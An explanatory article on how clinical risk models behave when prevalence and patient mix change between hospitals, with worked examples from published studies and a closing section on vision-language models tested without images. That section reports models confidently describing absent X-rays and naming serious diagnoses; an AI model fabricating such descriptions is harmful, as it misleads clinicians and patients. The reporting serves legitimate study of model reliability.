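Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, predicted which thyroid cancers would be resistant to radioactive iodine. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 212 patients from a hospital in Nanjing. They tested it on 90 other patients from that hospital and 122 from a hospital in Zhenjiang.

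| | Nanjing test patients | Zhenjiang |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant cancers | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| Average prediction | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Observed / predicted cases | 2.13 | 0.61 |
| AUC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |

Prevalence hardly changed here, so its effect can be separated from other causes. It was 15.1% in the training data, so the correction for Zhenjiang would be only −0.02 on the log-odds scale. The move doesn't explain the low slope either, since the slope was nearly as low in Nanjing. The model was overconfident from the start, which is unsurprising with only 32 resistant cancers in the training data.

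The direction of the error did change, from predicting half as many cases as occurred to predicting too many. One likely reason is a mutation in the promoter of the TERT gene, to which the model gives heavy weight. The mutation was present in 7.5% of the training patients, 2.2% of the Nanjing test patients and 23.8% of those in Zhenjiang. Tan and colleagues also mention differences in laboratory tests and treatment.

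Outcomes in the two cities may not be comparable. Median follow-up of patients without resistance was 33 months in the Nanjing data and 16 in Zhenjiang, so some cancers in Zhenjiang may have become resistant after follow-up ended. The two test sets also had only 14 and 18 resistant cancers. Tan and colleagues are right to recommend local recalibration, but 18 cases are too few to do it reliably.

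### Heart attacks at Ningbo

In *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms Using an Interpretable Stacked Deep Learning*, Tassaddiq, Albarakati and colleagues (2026) trained a network on PTB-XL, a public collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs), and tested it without adjustment on 15,931 ECGs from a hospital in Ningbo, China. Signs of a heart attack were present in 25.6% of the PTB-XL ECGs and 5.5% of those from Ningbo. The AUC for heart attacks fell only slightly, from 0.924 to 0.918.

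The middle column shows what a change in prevalence alone would have done at the same threshold.

| | PTB-XL test set | Ningbo, if only prevalence had changed | Ningbo, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Specificity | 91% | 91% | 76% |
| Share of positives that are correct | 75% | 34% | 18% |

The change in prevalence explains the fall from 75% to 34%, but not the rest of the drop. The network's scores must also have risen for patients both with and without a heart attack, which had the same effect as lowering the threshold. The recordings came from different equipment, and the team had to translate one set of diagnostic codes into another, but the results don't show which difference mattered. Tassaddiq and colleagues don't report a calibration slope.

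These figures are good evidence for the third view. The network flagged 28% of the Ningbo ECGs. With the sensitivity and specificity from PTB-XL, the two-class formula for unlabelled cases would put the prevalence at about 30%, more than five times the true figure. The AUC was stable, so it would not have revealed the error, and computing it requires diagnoses anyway.

The replacement formula could easily have gone wrong even with the true prevalence. The team gave each heart attack 2.9 times the normal weight in training to make up for their rarity. In theory, this makes the model start from a base rate of 50% instead of 25.6%. The right constant for the change in base rate is then −2.8, but someone who took the base rate from the published case counts would use −1.8.

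### Intensive care in the Netherlands

In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained models at three Dutch hospitals to predict whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. This happened to 7.1% of patients at Maasstad, 6.9% at OLVG and 5.9% at Amsterdam UMC. On new patients from its own hospital, each model's average prediction was close to the true rate. The table shows how the Maasstad and OLVG models performed at Amsterdam UMC.

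| Patients at Amsterdam UMC | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After heart surgery | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| All others | 7.6% | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| Everyone | 6.8% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

When only prevalence changes, a calibrated model's uncorrected average prediction lies between the old base rate and the new one. For the OLVG model, that range is 5.9% to 6.9%, so a change in prevalence alone cannot explain its average prediction of 10.0%.

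The Maasstad model would pass this check, because 6.8% lies between 5.9% and 7.1%. But it overestimated the risk after heart surgery nearly threefold and underestimated it for everyone else. Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, so its model's training data included no such patients. Lowering all the predictions to correct the average would worsen the errors for the other patients.

Dam and colleagues suggest that surgical technique and local rules for discharging patients explain part of the difference. OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive heart surgery. Hospital practice also affected the Amsterdam model, which relied most on whether anyone had measured a certain heart enzyme. Label shift was never very plausible here, because the outcome comes after the findings and depends on the care patients receive in between.

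### Appendicitis in two German cities

In the appendicitis study, too many things changed at once to separate their effects. Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, trained models on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg and tested them on 301 in Düsseldorf. The share with appendicitis was 57.2% in Regensburg and 76.2% in Düsseldorf, and the AUC of the best model fell from 0.96 to 0.85. The team suggests that the change in prevalence contributed to the poorer results, but a change in prevalence alone (label shift) would not have affected the AUC.

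Prevalence was higher in Düsseldorf partly because doctors there tended to refer children only once appendicitis was fairly clear. The children without appendicitis who still reached the hospital probably looked more like those who had it. The Düsseldorf children were also younger, and the two hospitals recorded different findings. Marcinkevičs and colleagues report no calibration slope.

Differences in the labels may also have lowered the AUC. For children who had surgery, the diagnosis came from tissue examined under a microscope. The others counted as having appendicitis if they had a high enough symptom score and an appendix at least 6 mm wide on ultrasound. The models used the score and the width as inputs, so these labels were easier to predict. In Regensburg, 38% of the children had surgery, compared with 81% in Düsseldorf, so a larger share of the Regensburg labels came from this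 rule.

### A correction that worked without local outcomes

A hospital can sometimes do nearly as well without using its own outcomes. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tests a twelve-output model on MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. The released model's mean predictions differed from the observed shares by an average of 25 percentage points. Adding the log-odds of each output's training base rate reduced the average difference to 1.4 points. The formula above gives the same constant for moving from a base rate of 50% to the training base rate.

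Platt scaling with local diagnoses did about as well as the simpler correction for most outputs. It did better where local prevalence differed most from training prevalence, as expected, because the simpler correction assumes the two are equal.

This result counts against the claim that every model needs recalibration with local outcomes. Slopes for the three conditions in the published excerpt of results ranged from 0.79 to 1.15, so case evidence had roughly the right weight, and the main error was a base rate that training had distorted. However, diagnoses from Boston were needed to show that the correction had worked, and changing the base rate alone would not have been enough at Ningbo.

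### Changes at the same hospital over time

Proponents of recurring validation also assume that models go wrong after a successful start. In their 2023 article, Van Calster and colleagues cite the record of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so anyone who judged mortality from the predictions would have thought it was rising. If only the base rate had changed, the average prediction would have fallen too. Surgeons were probably operating on sicker patients while care improved.

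In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) found much less change. They trained models to predict acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two German hospitals and tested them on patients from the following three or four years, including the pandemic. No AUC changed significantly, and calibration error did not clearly increase. The calibration curves did shift for sepsis and delirium at one hospital and slightly for sepsis at the other, but not for kidney injury.

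The study provides little evidence about changes in prevalence, because the disease rates were also fairly stable. The team artificially lowered the rate of kidney injury and saw no shift in calibration. But they lowered it in both the calibration data and the test data, so they tested the effect of a rare outcome rather than a change in prevalence.

Stable AUCs also did not reveal a practical problem at one hospital, where the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2% between 2018 and 2021, although the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Prevalence can't explain the extra alerts, which Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. They found no significant loss of clinical benefit at the thresholds they considered relevant, so a yearly check would have given reason to keep monitoring the alerts but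 no urgent need for a new model.

### How many outcomes a hospital needs

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. At the hospital where 30% of patients are ill, that takes about 330 to 670 patients. At the hospital where 2% are ill, it takes 5,000 to 10,000 patients, or 8 to 16 months at 20 scans a day. Sequential tests, run as outcomes arrive, can reveal a large error sooner.

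Even if the hospital keeps the slope at 1 and estimates only the intercept, the standard error is at least one divided by the square root of the number of ill patients. This is 0.10 for 100 ill patients and 0.24 for the 18 in Zhenjiang, where an error of that size would change the odds by about 27%. Estimating the slope as well adds uncertainty. If label shift is roughly true, a small hospital with a reliable figure for its prevalence may therefore do better with the replacement formula than with a regression on a few cases.

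Youssef and colleagues reply that even small amounts of local data can help. The appendicitis study gives limited support for this. Marcinkevičs and colleagues retrained their models with 80% of the Düsseldorf patients, about 240 children, and the best model's AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.87. The 0.87 had a standard deviation of 0.06, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Some outcomes also take a long time to arrive. The Dutch hospitals knew theirs after a week, but resistance to radioactive iodine can take years to appear. By the time a hospital has enough outcomes, its patients or equipment may have changed again.

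### When the local outcomes are misleading

A model that prompts effective treatment can make its own predictions look wrong. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 patients then have the complication, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrates it to 20%, doctors may stop treating similar patients, whose risk without treatment is still 40%. Van Calster and colleagues describe this problem for models that predict future events. It matters less for a disease that is already present when the model makes its prediction. Running the model in silent mode, where doctors don't see the outputs, avoids the problem, but it returns once they do.

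*A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) requires local validation data to use the same definition of the outcome as the development data. This is hard to guarantee when doctors disagree about the diagnosis. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. A hospital that diagnoses more liberally, as Mount Sinai did in the pneumonia study, will appear to have a higher base rate.

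Labelling habits can change within a hospital too. At the German hospitals, the kidney injury labels came from a fixed rule based on laboratory values, while the sepsis and delirium labels came from codes that staff entered at discharge. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that this is why calibration shifted only for sepsis and delirium. Recorded delirium had also become more common at one hospital as staff tried harder to recognise it, and the team discarded the earlier years because of likely mislabelling.

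Wrong labels can make it look as if a model gives the evidence the wrong weight. The model that moved from the 30% hospital to the 2% hospital has a true calibration slope of 1 there. If staff wrongly record 3% of healthy patients as ill, the apparent share of ill patients rises from 14% to 16.6% among those with the scan result and from 1.3% to 4.2% among everyone else. The calibration slope falls to 0.59, although the model gives the scan the correct weight. Recalibrating to these records would more than triple the predicted risk for patients without the scan result, and a later check against records with the same kind of errors would show perfect calibration.

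## Does prevalence change alone, and can unlabelled data show it?

The replacement formula and the estimators for unlabelled cases assume label shift, under which a model has the same sensitivity and specificity at every hospital. Introductory texts often teach that this is true of tests in general. Monaghan and colleagues, whose prostate cancer figures appear earlier, advise readers to consider both measures stable "for all intents and purposes", and mention only in a parenthesis that study design and patient selection can make them vary with prevalence.

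### Sensitivity and specificity in 6,909 studies

In 2023, researchers checked this against 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy from 92 Cochrane reviews. They sorted the studies within each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence and compared the odds of a correct result in each group with those in the lowest-prevalence group.

| Prevalence within the meta-analysis | Odds of flagging an ill patient | Odds of clearing a healthy patient |
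|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third quarter | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest quarter | 1.47 | 0.47 |

Where disease was more common, tests caught a larger share of ill patients and cleared a smaller share of healthy ones. The pattern was consistent across types of test, conditions and settings. Only 7 of the 92 reviews broke their results down by prevalence.

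Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, cite an earlier review of 23 meta-analyses, in which prevalence was significantly related to sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Specificity again tended to fall as prevalence rose, but sensitivity showed no overall trend. The differences were very large in some of the meta-analyses. For CT scans for blood clots in the lung, the estimated sensitivity was 69% and the specificity 97% in the study with the lowest prevalence (25%), compared with 98% and 58% in the study with the highest (82%). The likelihood ratio of a positive scan was about 25 in the first study and 2.4 in the second, although Bayes' rule treats it as a constant.

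### Why accuracy varies with prevalence

Since prevalence by itself can't change either measure, something else must differ between places with much disease and places with little.

One cause is that many diseases are the upper end of a continuous trait. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, and any measurement of glucose contains some error. People whose true value is close to the threshold are the most likely to get the wrong result. Suppose a test is wrong for 30% of people near the threshold and for 2% of everyone else, and two clinics each test 1,000 people:

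| | General practice | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ill | 20 | 200 |
| Just above the threshold | 80 | 200 |
| Just below the threshold | 200 | 300 |
| Clearly healthy | 700 | 300 |
| Prevalence | 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 84% |
| Specificity | 92% | 84% |

The test works equally well on any given person in both places, but a larger share of the specialist clinic's ill patients are clearly ill, and a larger share of its healthy patients are borderline. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this by shifting the trait's average while keeping the threshold fixed. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

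A test's sensitivity and specificity can also depend on how patients come to be tested. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial throat infection, evaluated on patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic, with orthopaedic patients as the healthy group. Sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In the general population, where the illness is milder, they were 72% and 92%. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% base rate, the probability of infection after a positive result is 78% using the hospital figures and 50% using the general population figures. Replacing the hospital base rate with the doctor's own doesn't fix the error, because the hospital likelihood ratio is wrong for the doctor's patients.

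Specificity was higher at the hospital in this example but fell as prevalence rose in the pooled studies, because the healthy groups differed. Orthopaedic patients have no throat symptoms that could cause false positives. When doctors refer only patients with suspicious symptoms, the healthy patients who reach the hospital resemble the ill ones, as probably happened with appendicitis in Düsseldorf. Medical writers call all such variation the spectrum effect.

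Some of the variation may come from errors in the reference standard, the method that decides who is truly ill. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* calculates that as prevalence rises, measured specificity falls further below its true value, while measured sensitivity gets closer to its true value. Suppose a test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, the reference standard has 90% and 95%, and their errors are independent. The test will appear to have a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 89% at a prevalence of 10%, and 75% and 85% at a prevalence of 40%. The pooled studies show the same pattern, but here the test itself has not changed. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows by simulation that reference errors also affect likelihood ratios, and that the direction of the effect depends on the kind of mistakes in the reference.

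If faulty references explained the whole pattern, label shift could still hold, but a hospital could get a bad estimate of its prevalence. The two-class formula needs the true sensitivity and specificity. With the rates measured at 10% prevalence, it would put the second hospital's prevalence at 59% instead of 40%.

### How far off the prevalence estimate could be

The pooled odds ratios indicate roughly how much accuracy changes when it does change. If a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at a low-prevalence hospital changed as much as the average test did between the lowest and highest quarters, its sensitivity would rise to 85% (the odds of flagging an ill patient would go from 4 to 5.88). Its specificity would fall to 81% (the odds of clearing a healthy patient would go from 9 to 4.23).

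If 40% of patients at the new hospital are ill, the model flags

0.855 × 0.40 + 0.191 × 0.60 = 45.7%

of them. A hospital that still relies on the old figures would calculate

(0.457 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 51%

The estimate is 11 points too high, and about 8 of these come from the change in specificity.

The error grows when the hospital uses this estimate to interpret a positive result. It would combine a base rate of 51% with the old likelihood ratio of 8 and conclude that a flagged patient has an 89% probability of disease. But the likelihood ratio has fallen to about 4.5, and only 75% of flagged patients are ill.

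The formula can also produce an impossible answer when a model moves from a high-prevalence hospital to a low-prevalence one. If the developers measured 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at the first hospital, the same odds ratios imply 73% and 95% at the second. With 5% of patients ill, the model flags 8.4% of them all. This is below the 10% that the formula gives when nobody is ill, so the estimated prevalence is −2%. An estimate clearly below zero in a large sample is therefore a sign that the label-shift assumption has failed.

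### Does this apply to a fixed model?

A defender of the replacement formula can object that these associations across studies don't show that any one test changes when prevalence does. An average over blood tests, scans and physical examinations may also be a poor guide to a particular image classifier.

Two of the possible causes should affect a fixed model less. People who read scans may call more of them positive when they expect more disease, but a fixed model gives the same output for the same image. Studies at high-prevalence hospitals may also have used lower thresholds, which would raise sensitivity and reduce specificity, as in the pooled data. But the odds ratios suggest that thresholds are not the only cause. For many tests, a threshold change that multiplies the odds of flagging an ill patient by some factor divides the odds of clearing a healthy one by roughly the same factor,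 so the two odds ratios should multiply to about 1. For the highest quarter, the product is 0.69. The tests seem to have become worse at separating ill patients from healthy ones, and a model would too if borderline patients were the reason.

The objection is strongest where there is a known reason for prevalence to change by itself. Resampling by diagnosis is the clearest case, and both reviews excluded case-control studies, in which researchers fix the number of ill patients. A seasonal outbreak may come close to changing prevalence alone, but news of it can bring in people with milder symptoms, and other winter infections can change how patients without the disease look.

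Moving a model to another hospital is much less likely to change prevalence alone. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes a model from Duke University, where 36 of the 78 test cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection. Emory's patients were also younger and more often Black, and those in the third collection were older. Performance fell at the new sites, and nobody could attribute the fall to any one of these differences. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* adds that a single change can affect both the causes and the effects of a disease.

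A hospital should therefore ask why its prevalence differs from the training data's. Correcting for a large difference caused by resampling is safer than correcting for a small one caused by referral.

### Two explanations for one positive rate

If a hospital doesn't know why its patients differ, it may hope to find out from the model's outputs. Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has been flagging 17% of patients at a prevalence of 10%, and the rate rises to 24%. Per 1,000 patients, either of these could be the reason:

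| | Before | Prevalence doubles | Specificity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 80 | 160 |
| Positive rate | 17% | 24% | 24% |
| Share of positives that are correct | 47% | 67% | 33% |

The positive rate depends on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Once the positive rate is known, any two of these determine the third, and the estimators described earlier take sensitivity and specificity as fixed. Without that assumption, a prevalence of 5% or 15% would fit the 24% just as well, each with a different specificity. Increasing the sample from a thousand patients to a million would measure the 24% more precisely but would not show which prevalence is right.

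A positive result is stronger grounds for treatment than before if prevalence has doubled, but weaker grounds if specificity has fallen.

The full distribution of the scores contains more information. Under label shift, the distribution of new scores must be a mixture of the old distributions for ill and healthy patients, in new proportions. If a new scanner adds a little to every score, there may be no such mixture that fits, and the hospital can then rule out label shift without any new diagnoses.

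But this check can fail completely. Suppose specificity fell because 100 of the 900 patients without the disease now have another condition that looks exactly like it on an X-ray. The model flags 80 of these 100 and 80 of the other 800, which gives the 160 false alarms in the last column of the table. Of the 1,000 patients, 200 have images typical of the disease and 800 have images typical of health, just as they would if prevalence had doubled. The two populations of images are identical, so no analysis of scores, features or pixels can tell them apart.

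### When both kinds of shift can occur

The same problem arises if prevalence and the mix of images may both change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited (2026)* studies an assumption that allows this, on the grounds that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are each too narrow for common tasks. Under this assumption, the new probability of each combination of image x and class k is the old one multiplied by one factor for the image and one for the class:

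P_new(x, k) = g(x) × h(k) × P_old(x, k)

The class factors add the same constant to every patient's log-odds, as in the replacement formula. But the image factor g can make any image more or less common, so for any constant, some g would reproduce the mix of images that the hospital sees. The images therefore cannot determine the constant.

In the two-hospital example, 5.7% of patients at the second hospital had the scan result with a likelihood ratio of 8. All three rows of this table fit that observation:

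| What changed | Constant | Probability with the scan result | Probability for everyone else | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | −3.04 | 14% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Both | −1.5 | 43% | 5.7% | 8% |
| Only the mix of images | 0 | 77% | 21% | 24.5% |

From the same unlabelled patients, a hospital will estimate a prevalence of 2% if it assumes label shift and 24.5% if it assumes covariate shift. Other constants would give any prevalence between 0 and 100%. The assumption therefore determines the estimate, and the hospital can't use the unlabelled data to check that assumption as long as both kinds of change are possible.

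### A procedure for identifying the kind of shift

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to identify the cause without labels from the new hospital by examining the images as well as the model's outputs. They use "covariate shift" loosely, to include a change in the share of women as well as a new scanner.

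The procedure needs a labelled reference set that represents the data on which the developers validated the model, and a set of new, unlabelled images. It also needs an encoder, a network that summarises each image as a list of numbers called features. The procedure uses a self-supervised encoder, which learns from images without labels. A network trained to find pneumonia may discard information about the scanner, but an encoder with no particular task is more likely to keep it.

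1. Compare the model's outputs on the reference and new images, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for each class. Compare the features too, using a test of the distance between the two sets. If neither comparison finds a significant difference after a correction for multiple tests, report no shift.
2. If there is a difference, estimate the prevalence among the new images. The method for this assumes label shift.
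3. Resample the reference set so that it has the estimated prevalence.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference is no longer significant, report a prevalence shift only.
5. If the features still differ, the images have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and now match, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report a covariate shift only.

Comparing both outputs and features is necessary because each misses some changes. In response to a reviewer, Roschewitz and colleagues gave these detection rates for 1,000 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection:

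| What changed | Test on outputs | Test on features |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of pneumonia | 100% | 65% |
| Share of women | 5% | 100% |
| Share of images from each scanner | 75% | 100% |

The two tests together detected nearly all of the shifts.

The full procedure was tested on PadChest, on American mammograms from six scanners, and on retinal photographs from three countries. The shifts were created by resampling, for instance by raising pneumonia prevalence from 4% to 20% or by drawing more images from one scanner. With 500 new images, or 250 examinations for the mammograms, the procedure correctly identified an average of 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts. It needed more images to identify small shifts than large ones. In the 2024 version of the work, which included a further collection of X-rays, the average for prevalence shifts rose from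 85% with 500 images to 95% with 1,000.

These are good results for a method that uses no new diagnoses, and they show that images contain information about the cause that outputs alone do not. But 91% is the chance of a correct verdict when only prevalence has changed. A hospital needs to know the chance that only prevalence has changed given that verdict, which depends on how often prevalence changes alone. For example, if mixed shifts are nine times as common as pure ones and the procedure misclassifies one in ten mixed shifts as pure, about half of its "prevalence only" verdicts will be wrong. Both numbers are invented, but the evidence on diagnostic accuracy suggests that pure prevalence shifts between hospitals may well be the exception.

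### Changes the procedure could misread

A reviewer of the 2025 version objected that, without labels, a change in prevalence is hard to tell from a model generalising poorly to new data. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that labels can take weeks to arrive, and agreed that outputs alone can't identify the shift, which is why they add the features. The reply is convincing for new scanners, which leave traces throughout an image. It doesn't cover the patients without the disease who have a condition that looks like it. In that case, resampling the reference set to a prevalence of 20% removes every difference in features and outputs, so the procedure gives the verdict "prevalence only" even when applied correctly.

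A change in labelling alone also goes undetected, because the images stay the same. Castro and colleagues use the term annotation shift for cases where hospitals define a class differently or follow different labelling policies. If a hospital begins to require a laboratory test before it records pneumonia, the procedure detects no shift, although the model's sensitivity and specificity against the new labels may be quite different. Correcting for this can require relabelling part of the data.

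Castro and colleagues use the term manifestation shift for a change in how the disease itself appears in the body, which includes the differences in severity behind the spectrum effect. If the encoder detects such a change, the procedure should report a covariate shift, as it would for a new scanner. Adjusting the images to look like the old scanner's would then be useless. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot separate a change of patients from a change of equipment, and suggest adding records of age, sex and scanner. These records would not help much with severity unless somebody had graded it, and Castro and colleagues say that manifestation shift can't be corrected without strong assumptions about what has changed. If the encoder misses the change, the procedure may report that only prevalence has changed.

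A scanner that raises the model's scores could also be mistaken for a mixed shift. Step 2 would estimate a higher prevalence from the higher scores, and step 3 would add ill patients to the reference set until its outputs resembled the new ones. The features would still differ because of the scanner, but the difference in outputs could disappear, which step 5 counts as evidence that prevalence has changed. The good results for covariate shifts suggest that this didn't happen often in the experiments, where most of the scanner changes were moderate.

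Sample size also affects the result, because step 4 treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that only prevalence has changed. With 100 images, the test may be too weak to detect the remaining difference. With a very large sample, it may detect differences too small to matter for diagnosis, and the procedure will then hardly ever report a pure prevalence shift.

The experiments could not reveal most of these problems. Every prevalence shift came from resampling, as in the tests of the replacement formula, so the spectrum effect was absent.

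### Correcting for the wrong kind of shift

Misidentifying the kind of shift matters because correcting for one kind can do harm under another. Roschewitz and colleagues show this in an appendix to the 2024 version, using a pneumonia model and the PadChest images. In the first test, they raised prevalence from 3% to 20%. The prevalence estimated from unlabelled data matched the true value, and correcting the outputs restored calibration. In the second, they instead raised one of the two scanners' share of the images from 40% to 90%. The same correction made calibration much worse than leaving the outputs alone. When they changed both prevalence and the scanner mix, the correction failed to restore calibration.

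Before the model's positive rate rose to 24%, 47% of flagged patients were ill. If specificity has fallen, the true share is now 33%, so a hospital that keeps using the old figure will overestimate the probability by 14 percentage points. If it instead assumes label shift, it will estimate that prevalence has doubled to 20% and multiply every patient's odds by 2.25. This gives flagged patients a probability of 67%, which is 33 points too high. The correction raises the probability when it should lower it, because it counts the extra false alarms as extra disease.

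A few confirmed diagnoses can distinguish between these two explanations. If the hospital follows up 30 randomly chosen flagged patients, it should expect about 20 to be ill if prevalence has doubled and about 10 if specificity has fallen. If it concluded that prevalence had doubled when more than half were ill, and that specificity had fallen when fewer than half were, it would be right more than 95% of the time. Thirty patients would be enough to stop this hospital from doubling its base rate by mistake, but they are far too few to estimate a calibration slope and intercept, and they would not reveal a smaller change or a mixture of the two.

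## Does removing the evidence show whether a model used it?

A hospital can use confirmed diagnoses to measure how often a model is right, but not to determine whether it used the image. An evaluator can test this more directly by withholding the image, blanking it out or swapping in another patient's, then running the model again with the rest of the input unchanged. If the output never changes, the model is not using the image, but other results are harder to interpret.

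Most of these experiments use vision-language models, which receive an image and a question and answer in words.

### Changed answer frequencies in visual question answering

The problem first became prominent with questions about everyday photographs. A model could do well by answering "tennis" to any question that began "What sport", because tennis was the most common answer in both the training and the test data. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, redistributed the questions so that the common answers differed between the two sets. "Skiing" became the most common answer to "What sport" in the new test set.

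| | Accuracy, original split | Accuracy, changed answer frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer to that type of question | 35.1% | 8.4% |
| Model that receives only the question | 48.2% | 20.2% |
| Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model | 55.9% | 26.9% |
| Winner of a 2016 competition | 61.0% | 34.4% |

On yes-or-no questions, the widely used model fell from 78.5% to 35.3%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

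This test was harsher than an ordinary change in base rates. Agrawal and colleagues put all questions with the same opening words and the same answer in either the training set or the test set, so the right answer to a test question had almost never been right in training for questions that opened the same way. Under Bayes' rule, an answer with a prior of zero also has a posterior of zero, however clear the photograph is. The results show that the models relied heavily on answer frequencies, but they don't show that the models ignored the photographs. The last two models in the table still beat the question-only model by 7 and 14 percentage points.

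### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to leading models without any picture. On average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing picture without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call this a mirage. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models did this 90% to 100% of the time.

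They also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but the model named a disease more often, so it was not reproducing the general population's base rates. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that this tendency to name diseases reflects the images in the training data, which people tend to collect because they show something noteworthy. The prompt, which said that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", may also have encouraged the model to name a disease. Under either explanation, the general population's base rate would be the wrong value to use as the old base rate in the replacement formula.

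### How much accuracy remains without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated

ratio = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They kept between 60% and 99% on individual benchmarks, and kept the most on the medical ones.

Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. Suppose a model answers 60% of five-option questions correctly with images and 45% without, a ratio of 75%. Random guessing would get 20%, so the model scores 40 points above chance with images and 25 points above chance without them, which lowers the ratio to 62.5%. The effect is larger for yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 70% with images and guesses randomly without them, scoring 50%, has a ratio of 71% before subtracting chance and 0% after.

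The published counts allow the same correction for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option medical questions:

| | With images | Without images | Ratio | Ratio after removing chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

In the last row, adding images raises accuracy by 39.9 points, which contradicts the paper's statement that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. The counts may come from a separate run.

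Even the corrected ratio doesn't fully separate case evidence from training base rates, because many medical questions also describe the patient's age, symptoms and history, which a good doctor would use as evidence. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from one medical journal, but from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from another. Gu and colleagues then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text. On these, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with images and 37.7% without, still well above the 20% expected from guessing.

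The model may have memorised some of these questions, since many are online. The answer options also helped. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, accuracy without images fell to 20%. The original wrong options may have revealed the right one, because exam writers choose wrong options that resemble it.

### The text-only model that beat radiologists

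ReXVQA is a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers. The model cannot process images, but on new questions it did better than every leading multimodal model they compared and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

The radiologists in *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) were three residents, doctors still in specialist training, who answered questions on 200 cases. The best of them scored 77.3%. GPT-4o wrote the four-option questions from radiology reports, and its wording and choice of wrong options could easily contain patterns that a model can learn from 100,000 examples. The residents hadn't trained on these questions. Like ranking patients by their hospital alone, the text-only model's result shows how much of a test score is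 possible without looking at the patient, but not how a model that receives the X-ray arrives at its answer.

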